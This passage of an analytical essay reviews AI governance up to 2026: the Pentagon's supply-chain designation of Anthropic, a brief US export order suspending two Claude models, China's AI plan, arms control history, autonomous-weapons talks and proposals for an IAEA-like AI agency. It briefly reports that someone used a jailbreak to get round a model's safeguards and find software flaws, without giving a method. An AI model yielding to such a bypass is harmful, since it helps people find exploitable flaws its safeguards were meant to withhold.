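Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the measures were "illegal and baseless" and that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law at issue in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she found that a company's usage restrictions did not amount to that. She also found no legal basis for Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business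 with Anthropic, a point the government conceded, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. But she left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge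 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration urged the full court on 18 November to refuse.

The dispute shows how much weaker the government's position is than it was with aircraft. Anthropic estimated that the exclusion had cost it billions of dollars in business, though no court made that finding. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the loss came from other firms that feared for their defence contracts, since the Pentagon's own contract was worth far less. Even so, Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares eight weeks after losing in the appeals court. An aircraft manufacturer that lost the Air Force as a customer in 1950 would have struggled to find investors. Governments were expected to be the main customer for AI, but they have not been.

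The dispute also shows a difficulty with seeding and harvesting that the computing case did not. The Pentagon could use the computers it bought in the 1980s as it liked, but a frontier model has limits trained into it by its developer, who goes on producing new versions. The government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the version of Claude built for government after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A government that leaves a technology to companies may find the companies' terms built into it at harvest.

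Allen and Chan's claim about tension held, but it was cautious. It covered only "some" institutions, and a newspaper reader in 2017 who knew about DeepMind could have made it. Allen and Chan could not have foreseen how the tension would change. In 2018 Google's staff wanted to leave military work and the Pentagon let the company do so, but in 2026 it forced out Anthropic, which wanted to keep its military contract with two exceptions.

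### Who decides on access and release

The US government came closest to leading on access to AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that required it to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to a limited group of customers.

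The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when nothing leaves the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

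The government's reasons are known mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing them down. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details, and that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards, which someone had used to find software flaws. It argued that the flaws were minor, that other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

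Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had approved a partial return of Mythos 5 by late June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to selected American organisations that the government had approved, and Anthropic was to negotiate wider access with officials, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. DW reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

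For 18 days, officials decided who could use two of the most capable models in the world, without owning a model, paying for one or passing a new law. In this respect AI looked more like nuclear technology than like the internet. But the government was improvising: it acted after the models were on sale, and its order led to a shutdown for the Americans it was not meant to affect. Companies still chose what to train and, normally, when to release it.

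Four months later, on 4 October 2026, Trump announced a body with a grander-sounding name, the "Super Intelligence Force", and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders he named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump had said that he would model it on the Space Force, the military branch he founded in his first term, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

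The Space Force has its own personnel and a budget for satellites. The new force is a task force that reports to the president and his chief of staff and will not operate as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Its charter directs it to review AI risks and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and to recommend better responses under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. It has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027.

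Clayton explained his task by saying that "the risk of not being first is high". Advocates of a Manhattan-style project make the same argument, but the administration drew a different conclusion. Trump resisted tighter regulation for fear of helping Chinese firms. Days before announcing the force, he hosted the companies' executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The report could still propose a larger role for the state, and putting an intelligence chief in charge would make that easier. As of early December 2026, though, the force had no laboratory to run and no models to license.

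The expectation about access held in part. Officials could withdraw a released model, but American companies did not generally need permission before releasing one. The other three parts failed, so the overall expectation of government leadership held in part only because of this power over access. The result was far from what people with the Manhattan Project in mind expected.

### China's state plan

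A government might lead AI development better under a different political system, and China's July 2017 AI plan is the obvious test. American readers often took the plan to mean that the Chinese state would run the technology.

The plan was less of a state project than it sounded. Its 1 trillion renminbi figure was a target for the size of the industry, not a budget. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed market-led development among the plan's basic principles and gave companies the main role in choosing technical approaches. Later in 2017 the science ministry picked a "national team" of companies to build shared AI platforms, with Baidu leading in self-driving cars, Alibaba in smart cities, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech.

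China therefore resembles the United States on ownership, since companies own its best-known models. DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund and was not part of the 2017 national team. Funding is harder to assess, because Chinese local governments and state-backed funds provide support for AI that is difficult to add up. Private spending is certainly large. Alibaba alone said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion renminbi, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. The main customer is also hard to identify. Police forces and city governments were important buyers of Chinese facial recognition, but the public and businesses use the chatbots.

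China's government does lead on access. Since August 2023, its rules have required a security assessment and registration for generative AI services that are offered to the Chinese public and able to influence public opinion. In practice, officials review the main chatbots before release. The United States had no such general requirement, and its June order came after the models had gone on sale. But the Chinese rules mostly concern what a model may output, so they are clearer evidence that the state controls publication than that it directs research.

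These rules also help to settle the claim in Allen and Chan's first lesson that some governments would enact extraordinary measures. The American order was one for 18 days, because it took away a company's normal freedom to sell its product. The Chinese rules are a second if the freedom to market new software also counts, as it probably should. On that reading the claim narrowly held, though neither measure was as radical as the Atomic Energy Act.

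China's 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it is too early to know whether China will succeed. If it does, the plan will deserve only part of the credit, because planners did not choose all the companies responsible.

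## Arms control for military AI

China's registration rules and the American order against Anthropic both restrained companies. Arms control requires more of governments, because they have to restrain their own armed forces and trust rivals to do the same. Allen and Chan thought that nobody could stop armed forces from using AI more widely, but that governments could still manage the resulting race.

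A ban that the leading powers obeyed would contradict the first part, but testing the second part requires a standard for "managed". *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a CNAS study, counts arms control as successful only when it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use. By that standard, a signed agreement is little evidence of success by itself, and a tacit understanding counts if both sides keep it.

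### The ban on bombing from the air

The 1899 Hague moratorium covered projectiles dropped from balloons "or by other new methods of similar nature", which was broad enough to include aeroplanes. By Allen and Chan's account, the powers had abandoned it by 1907, and European air fleets grew from 50 aircraft in 1910 to 700 in 1914, nearly doubling each year on average. Some scholars speak of an arms race once annual growth passes 10%, according to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). However, a force that starts with 50 aircraft can grow that fast far more easily than a whole army can.

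Scharre and Lamberth record that a second Hague conference in 1907 renewed the moratorium, which had expired a few years earlier, and also prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means". But France, Germany and Russia did not sign the renewal, so it is fair to say that three of the main powers of 1914 had "abandoned" the moratorium. Restraint at sea was also weakening in peacetime. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Arms control over emerging technologies* (2019), a British admiral reportedly called submarine warfare "un-English" in 1901. The Royal Navy acquired its first submarine that year, and by 1914 it had more of them than the German navy.

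About a month after the First World War began, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany went on to launch 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids against Britain. Scharre and Lamberth partly blame the design of the Hague rules, which let commanders bomb a town only if the enemy was defending it. The delegates at The Hague had not foreseen how little any defence could do against aircraft. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on military aircraft might have had a better chance of succeeding than limits on their use.

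The 1899 conference also banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Germany got around the wording at Ypres in April 1915 by releasing chlorine from canisters, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. Yet states agreed on a new ban in 1925, and in the Second World War the major powers held large stocks of gas but almost never used it against an enemy who could reply in kind. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the change to experience, since armies had hoped in 1915 that gas might break the stalemate but knew by 1939 that it would bring retaliation and little advantage. Allen and Chan drew their lesson from another of the conference's prohibitions, which states gave up.

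### When rivals accept limits

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed cases from the medieval crossbow to nuclear treaties to find out why some limits on weapons last. They grouped the causes into desirability and feasibility.

The desirability of arms control depends on the balance between a weapon's military value and its "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and the danger of upsetting a political or military order. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but the states that have them have kept them because they are so effective. Each state also weighs its wish to keep a weapon against its wish to deny it to rivals, so restraint usually lasts only while each side fears that the other would respond in kind.

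The feasibility of arms control depends on whether the line between permitted and forbidden conduct is clear, whether states can keep to it in war, whether they can verify one another's compliance, and how many of them have to agree. An agreement's legal form made little difference in the cases studied. Governments broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement formed in 1985, has restricted exports that could help states make chemical or biological weapons.

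This history supports Allen and Chan's belief that states can manage an arms race. Five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely to avoid the cost of competing to build battleships, and the United States and the Soviet Union later limited several kinds of missile. But conditions favoured those agreements, because few states had to agree, the limits applied in peacetime, and each side could watch the other's shipyards or photograph its missile sites from orbit.

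Military AI lacks most of these advantages. It is widely available, so many states would have to comply. It is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so Scharre and Lamberth thought banning all of it was impractical but saw some prospect of limiting particular uses. For weapons that do not yet exist, they advised basing rules on a weapon's intended effect, since nobody can predict the technical details.

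Checking compliance may be the hardest part, because a missile that picks its own targets can look exactly like one that does not. Inspectors could examine the software, but the owner could replace it after they left. States could instead limit what is visible. If they were worried about swarms of autonomous drones, they could prohibit all small armed drones, just as some Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. States could also regulate behaviour, such as how uncrewed warships act near other vessels. But neither method would reveal what part AI plays in a rival's nuclear command system.

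Maas took a more hopeful view of the nuclear record in 2019. Two of the three lessons in his article's abstract are that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions embody them, and that organised communities of experts can set arms control in motion. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), illustrates the point about norms with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which helped to stigmatise nuclear weapons. The briefing also credits experts with providing the knowledge on which nuclear safeguards rest.

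Maas also expected many military uses of AI to suffer "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex, tightly connected systems. He concluded that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. If he is right, states could agree on human control, keep the agreement, and still have the accidents it was meant to prevent.

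### The campaigners' precedents

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations founded in 2013, read history differently and pointed to weapons that states had banned. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates, used as its main precedent the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which states adopted before armies had put such weapons into general use.

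*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the ban on blinding lasers and the 1997 landmine treaty with the campaign on autonomous weapons. Sweden and Switzerland took up the laser issue in 1986. The ICRC then held four expert meetings on how the weapons damage eyes and affect the lives of blinded soldiers. The ICRC tried to persuade officials and avoided public shaming. The United States moved from opposing a ban to leading support for one, and it secured a narrow text that covers weapons designed to blind but not accidental injuries. Armies gave up little because they could still use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle an enemy.

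Landmines were harder to ban because armies had used them for decades and considered them indispensable. Campaigners published hospital data, photographs of people who had lost limbs, and studies that disputed the mines' military usefulness. When CCW talks ended in a weak compromise, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. Only states that supported a ban had full votes there, and a two-thirds majority could settle disagreements. Governments signed the treaty in Ottawa 14 months later. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. Rosert and Sauer still judged the treaty one of the most effective in arms control, because it almost ended the use, production and trade of the mines, even among states that never joined.

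| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Small, since other lasers stayed legal | Armies thought it high, campaigners disputed it | High: faster reactions, no radio link for an enemy to jam |
| Typical injury | Permanent blindness | Loss of limbs | None |
| Ease of definition | Easy | Easy | Hard, because autonomy is a function that many weapons can have |
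| Governments in the lead | Sweden and France | Canada | No comparable champion |
| Where states negotiated | The CCW | Outside the CCW | The CCW |

Rosert and Sauer concluded that the campaign had copied a method unsuited to its subject. They argued that the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers might weaken as the machines improved, but the claim that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity would not. They advised campaigners to stop asking for a ban on a category of weapon and instead ask for a rule that humans must keep control. Only 30 CCW parties then supported a ban, which Rosert and Sauer considered too few to take the issue out of the CCW, as Canada had done with landmines.

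Later events have weakened the landmine precedent. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, announced that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. They had given up mines when they felt safe, and their reversal once they felt threatened is consistent with Scharre and Lamberth's emphasis on military value.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has been the main forum for autonomous weapons since 2014. Its parties held informal expert meetings for three years and then set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017. For years the group could only discuss and report on the subject. Campaigners complained that it was "going slow and aiming low", as Rosert and Sauer recount. By 2026 the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

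The UN General Assembly moved faster, partly because it decides by majority vote and its resolutions are not binding. In 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report. The United States was among the 164 states that voted for it, but by 2025 it was voting against the successor text. In October 2026, almost as many states, 163, voted in the First Committee for a resolution that went much further and called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Turkish news site Anews.

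The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of that year. Campaigners counted more than 95 states at the conference that supported a treaty, Anews reported. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) in the Pakistani newspaper The News International.

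Those objections were enough because the conference worked by consensus, so any of the 128 parties could block a proposal. In a vote, 95 states could have defeated the three. The consensus rule also let governments obstruct through procedure. Russian objections to procedural rules forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier in the week, and procedural disputes prevented the conference from reviewing how states apply the convention. Negotiators worked until after 4 a.m. on the last night and settled on a text that left the disputed question open. It gives the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

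Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty remained possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions fit, because the experts now have instructions to develop an instrument, which they lacked in 2020, but the states that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

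Supporters of a treaty have two ways around the veto. Rosert and Sauer pointed out that consensus is a tradition of the CCW and that its parties could in principle vote by majority. Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2020 Campaigners Kit* (2020) suggested this by recalling how the landmine and cluster munition treaties came about. AMC Insights (2026) proposed the same route, modelled on the Oslo process that produced the cluster munitions ban. It conceded that such a treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but expected the standard to spread, since using cluster munitions now damages a state's reputation.

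Either route could produce a treaty without the United States, Russia or Israel. Campaigners and sceptics disagree mainly about whether such a treaty would be worth having. The norm set by the landmine treaty has changed the behaviour of states that never signed the treaty. But Scharre and Lamberth cite the lawyer Rebecca Crootof's argument that it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. Autonomous weapons are probably a harder case than landmines, because the major armed forces expect a larger advantage from them.

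### Autonomous weapons in recent wars

Armed forces already use AI in war on a large scale. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude in the Iran campaign, and Israel used a program called Lavender to identify suspected fighters in Gaza as targets. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing intelligence officers, that some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. The Israeli army rejected that account and said its analysts examined each target independently.

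None of this necessarily involved an autonomous weapon, because people still approved the attacks. A remotely piloted drone isn't one either if its operator chooses the target and decides to fire. The clearest examples of autonomous weapons are older. Rosert and Sauer describe the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, as fully autonomous. It is a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Air defence systems that shoot down incoming missiles have worked without human approval for decades, most of them without AI.

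The evidence is thinner for newer weapons. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in 2020, and that the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had killed someone while operating this way. In Ukraine both sides fit drones with software that keeps steering towards a target after jamming has cut the operator's signal. Most of these drones fall outside the definition because the operator has usually picked the target by then. Letting the software pick the target as well may take little more than an update.

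Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far a human was involved in a given attack. If investigators cannot verify after a strike that a person approved it, a rival government would have trouble enforcing a rule that requires human approval.

A case involving a human-operated weapon gives some support to Maas's warning about accidents. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraq-Kuwait border, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The soldiers operating it had the authority to hold their fire, but only about a minute to question the classification. The accident shows that having a human in charge may not be enough to prevent such errors, though one case cannot show that human control is generally inadequate.

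### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China have made more progress bilaterally than the CCW's 128 parties have made together. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats this as a sign that the two countries share an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends.

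The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons meets several of Scharre and Lamberth's conditions. It involves only two countries and sets one limit that is easy to state. It is also easy to keep, because neither leader has much reason to let software decide to use nuclear weapons, so it is hard to know whether the agreement changed anything. The United States had already made human control its policy in 2022, and neither country can inspect the other's command system.

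Trump and Xi took the next step when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two days before the Geneva conference ended. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account on CNBC the next day. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he said the presidents agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

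Those two phrases describe different commitments. A rule about any military decision would cover a single drone selecting a vehicle to strike, while a rule about major actions would allow that strike as long as a person had launched the wider operation. Later in the interview Bessent again spoke of a "major military operation", which suggests the narrower commitment. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies each target or a general who approved a campaign weeks earlier.

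The Chinese account is more general. Global Times (2026), a state newspaper citing the official news agency Xinhua, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions, and Xi's words read more like a proposal for further work than a record of an agreement. The two accounts are compatible, since leaders can agree on more than their press offices publish. But the claim that China accepted a rule about military decisions rests on one American official who was listing the achievements of the president's trip.

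According to Rosert and Sauer, China has sent signals since 2018 that observers took as support for a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them. A government could hold that position, endorse human control in general terms and still build the weapons. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. That agreement does not oblige a state to give up a weapon, and neither do other non-binding efforts on responsible military use, such as the American-led Political Declaration and the REAIM summits.

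### A verdict on each part

Allen and Chan expected that nobody could prevent wider military use of AI, and they were right. Armed forces adopted AI for analysis, targeting and drones, and no treaty stopped them. Allen and Chan deserve limited credit, because an attentive newspaper reader would have predicted the same in 2017. Military AI did not follow the Hague precedent of 1899, when the powers accepted a moratorium and later dropped it. By 2026 the leading powers had never accepted a moratorium on military AI. Campaigners had sought only to prohibit or control weapons that choose their own targets, not to ban all military AI.

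Campaigners against autonomous weapons have so far failed to repeat the success of the laser ban. The laser campaign took nine years, from 1986 to 1995, and produced a ban before the weapons spread. Talks on autonomous weapons have lasted twelve years without a ban, and weapons that arguably meet the definition were in service before the talks began. A treaty outside the CCW remains possible, but unlike the laser ban, it would come too late to be pre-emptive.

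The expectation that states can manage the race is not yet tested. The United States and China have made two statements on human control in two years, but neither statement is known to have changed what either country builds or deploys, so they do not meet the standard of restraint. The lack of a treaty from the Geneva talks does not yet show that the expectation has failed. The nuclear powers took 18 years from the first use of the bomb to sign their first treaty limiting nuclear tests, in 1963. Allowing the same time after the publication of Allen and Chan's study would give states until 2035.

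## International control and a nuclear-style agency for AI

In 1946 the US government proposed that every country, including the United States, hand over the dangerous parts of nuclear technology to an international body. This was more ambitious than arms control treaties, which leave weapons in the hands of states and limit what states do with them. People who want similar control over AI often start with this episode, which *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines in detail with AI in mind.

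### The plans of 1946

Proposals of this kind began before anyone had tested a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. Within months of Hiroshima, the idea became official policy. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission, and the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to work out what the United States should propose to it.

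A group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, did the detailed work. They assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own all uranium mining and refining, run every activity that could lead to a bomb, and supply states with fuel for power stations. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and its bombs last.

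The plan also relied on an untested technical fix. The consultants hoped that "denaturing" reactor fuel, by adding another form of the same element, would make it very hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the report became public, and it never worked as hoped.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and changed it. He left mining and refining to private firms, demanded swift punishment for violators, and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what the Soviets had and then withdraw before giving up much itself.

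On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick [living] and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would destroy all atomic bombs, which then meant American bombs, within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

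In December, ten members voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the UN commission was dissolved in 1952, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body the Americans had proposed.

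### Why the plan got a hearing and why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe give four reasons why such a radical idea got as far as it did. Many people expected the next major war to be atomic and to kill millions. The Second World War had convinced them that ordinary politics had failed. The United States was already helping to build new institutions, including the UN and the Bretton Woods system for managing the world economy. And the scientists who had worked on the bomb used their great prestige to organise in favour of international control.

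Much of the official support was shallow, though. Baruch and other officials who put American power first could back negotiations because the talks reassured the public and the Soviet Union would take the blame if they failed. By mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, argued for international control in a Cabinet meeting just before he retired, when this carried little risk for him. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates of bold policies should look for officials who are about to leave office.

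The same fear led people to take violent proposals seriously. Several American generals favoured using force to stop a Soviet bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic strikes on its nuclear facilities. The threat to attack a rival's AI infrastructure that Hendrycks and colleagues described is similar but milder.

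Researchers disagree about the main cause of the plan's failure. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) concluded in a RAND study that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Some evidence from the time supports this. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the process, and a physicist advising the Soviet delegation expected any controlling body to be American in practice.

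Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined: several causes were each strong enough to produce it. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away, so many American officials saw little reason to bargain. Any inspection scheme open enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet facilities to attack.

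The evidence favours the view that US-Soviet rivalry would have defeated any plan, and that better terms than Baruch's would have changed little. But historians have written much more about Washington than about Moscow, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. If the plan failed because of Baruch's terms, a fairer offer might have succeeded, and the designers of an AI agency should concentrate on who gives up what, and when.

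Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND add a comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed. By 1968 each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The researchers think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

American officials were drawing lessons from the episode long before AI became a concern. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* came out in the 1970s, as negotiators prepared for the second round of strategic arms talks with Moscow, and its foreword recommended the study to them as instructive. Applied to AI, the lesson is that leaders take bold proposals seriously for a short time after a technology frightens them, and that most of these proposals then fail because of rivalry and distrust. In the nuclear case, that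 time lasted about sixteen months, from Hiroshima to the vote in December 1946. The lesson would be contradicted if the leading powers created a strong international authority, or if the technology caused great alarm and no leading government proposed one.

Zaidi and Dafoe also gave reasons why AI might turn out differently. Private companies were developing it, its dangers were harder to see than those of a bomb, and it would be harder for other states to verify. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop being worth having.

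### Proposals for an AI version of the IAEA

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich observed in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that calls for global governance of AI grew after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful systems. Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. António Guterres said the next month that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one.

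This proposal went beyond the IAEA's powers. IAEA inspectors check that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the agency can report violations to the Security Council. It cannot close a plant, and it does not control the arsenals of the nuclear powers. A body that could restrict what an American company deploys would be closer to the authority proposed in 1946, so the comparison with the IAEA made the idea sound more familiar than it was.

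*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) divided the work among four possible bodies. A commission would build expert agreement on risks and opportunities, and a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would widen access to advanced AI, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety. Separating the functions is useful because states might agree to create one body while refusing the others.

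Critics objected on technical, commercial and strategic grounds. The technical objection was that AI is software. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), an article on AI and international law, contrasts it with nuclear energy, which consists of well-defined techniques that use specific materials found only in some places. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn added, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), that companies profit by making their models widely available, which makes it harder to stop them from spreading. They also argued that a state's first nuclear weapon gives it a clear and proven advantage, whereas the strategic value of AI grows by degrees, so there is no obvious threshold for inspectors to enforce.

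The second, political objection, raised by several writers in Hatz's review, was that governments did not agree about AI's risks as they had about the bomb after Hiroshima. The third, institutional objection was that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and AI might change faster than any agency could respond. For these reasons, many researchers expected a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead of a single agency.

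In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) argued that the suitable governance model depends on how AI develops. A broad structure like that for nuclear technology might suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. Low-risk AI might suit governance like that of the internet, and AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain might need rules closer to those for genetic engineering.

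An agency could monitor the chips that train models instead of the software, so the technical objection to international control has proved weaker than the political one.

### What states created

Since 2023 governments have held a series of international AI summits and set up two UN bodies. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on investment and economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 also ended with a non-binding declaration.

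The summits produced something like the expert commission that Ho and colleagues described. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has since published editions of it.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, discussed an international agency but did not recommend creating one at that stage. In August 2025 the General Assembly instead set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and publish an annual assessment of the evidence. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States among the two against.

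| Body | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946 | To own uranium mines and dangerous plants, and to license and inspect civilian ones | States never created it |
| IAEA, founded in 1957 | To inspect civilian nuclear activities and report violations to the Security Council | Cannot close plants or control the nuclear powers' arsenals |
| AI summits, since 2023 | To issue declarations and collect voluntary commitments | Cannot inspect companies or bind states |
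| UN scientific panel, set up in 2025 | To assess and summarise evidence | Cannot prescribe policy or compel companies to share data |
| UN Global Dialogue, set up in 2025 | To bring governments and others together to discuss AI governance | Cannot adopt binding rules |
| UN Security Council | To order measures that bind every UN member | Any of its five permanent members can veto a measure |

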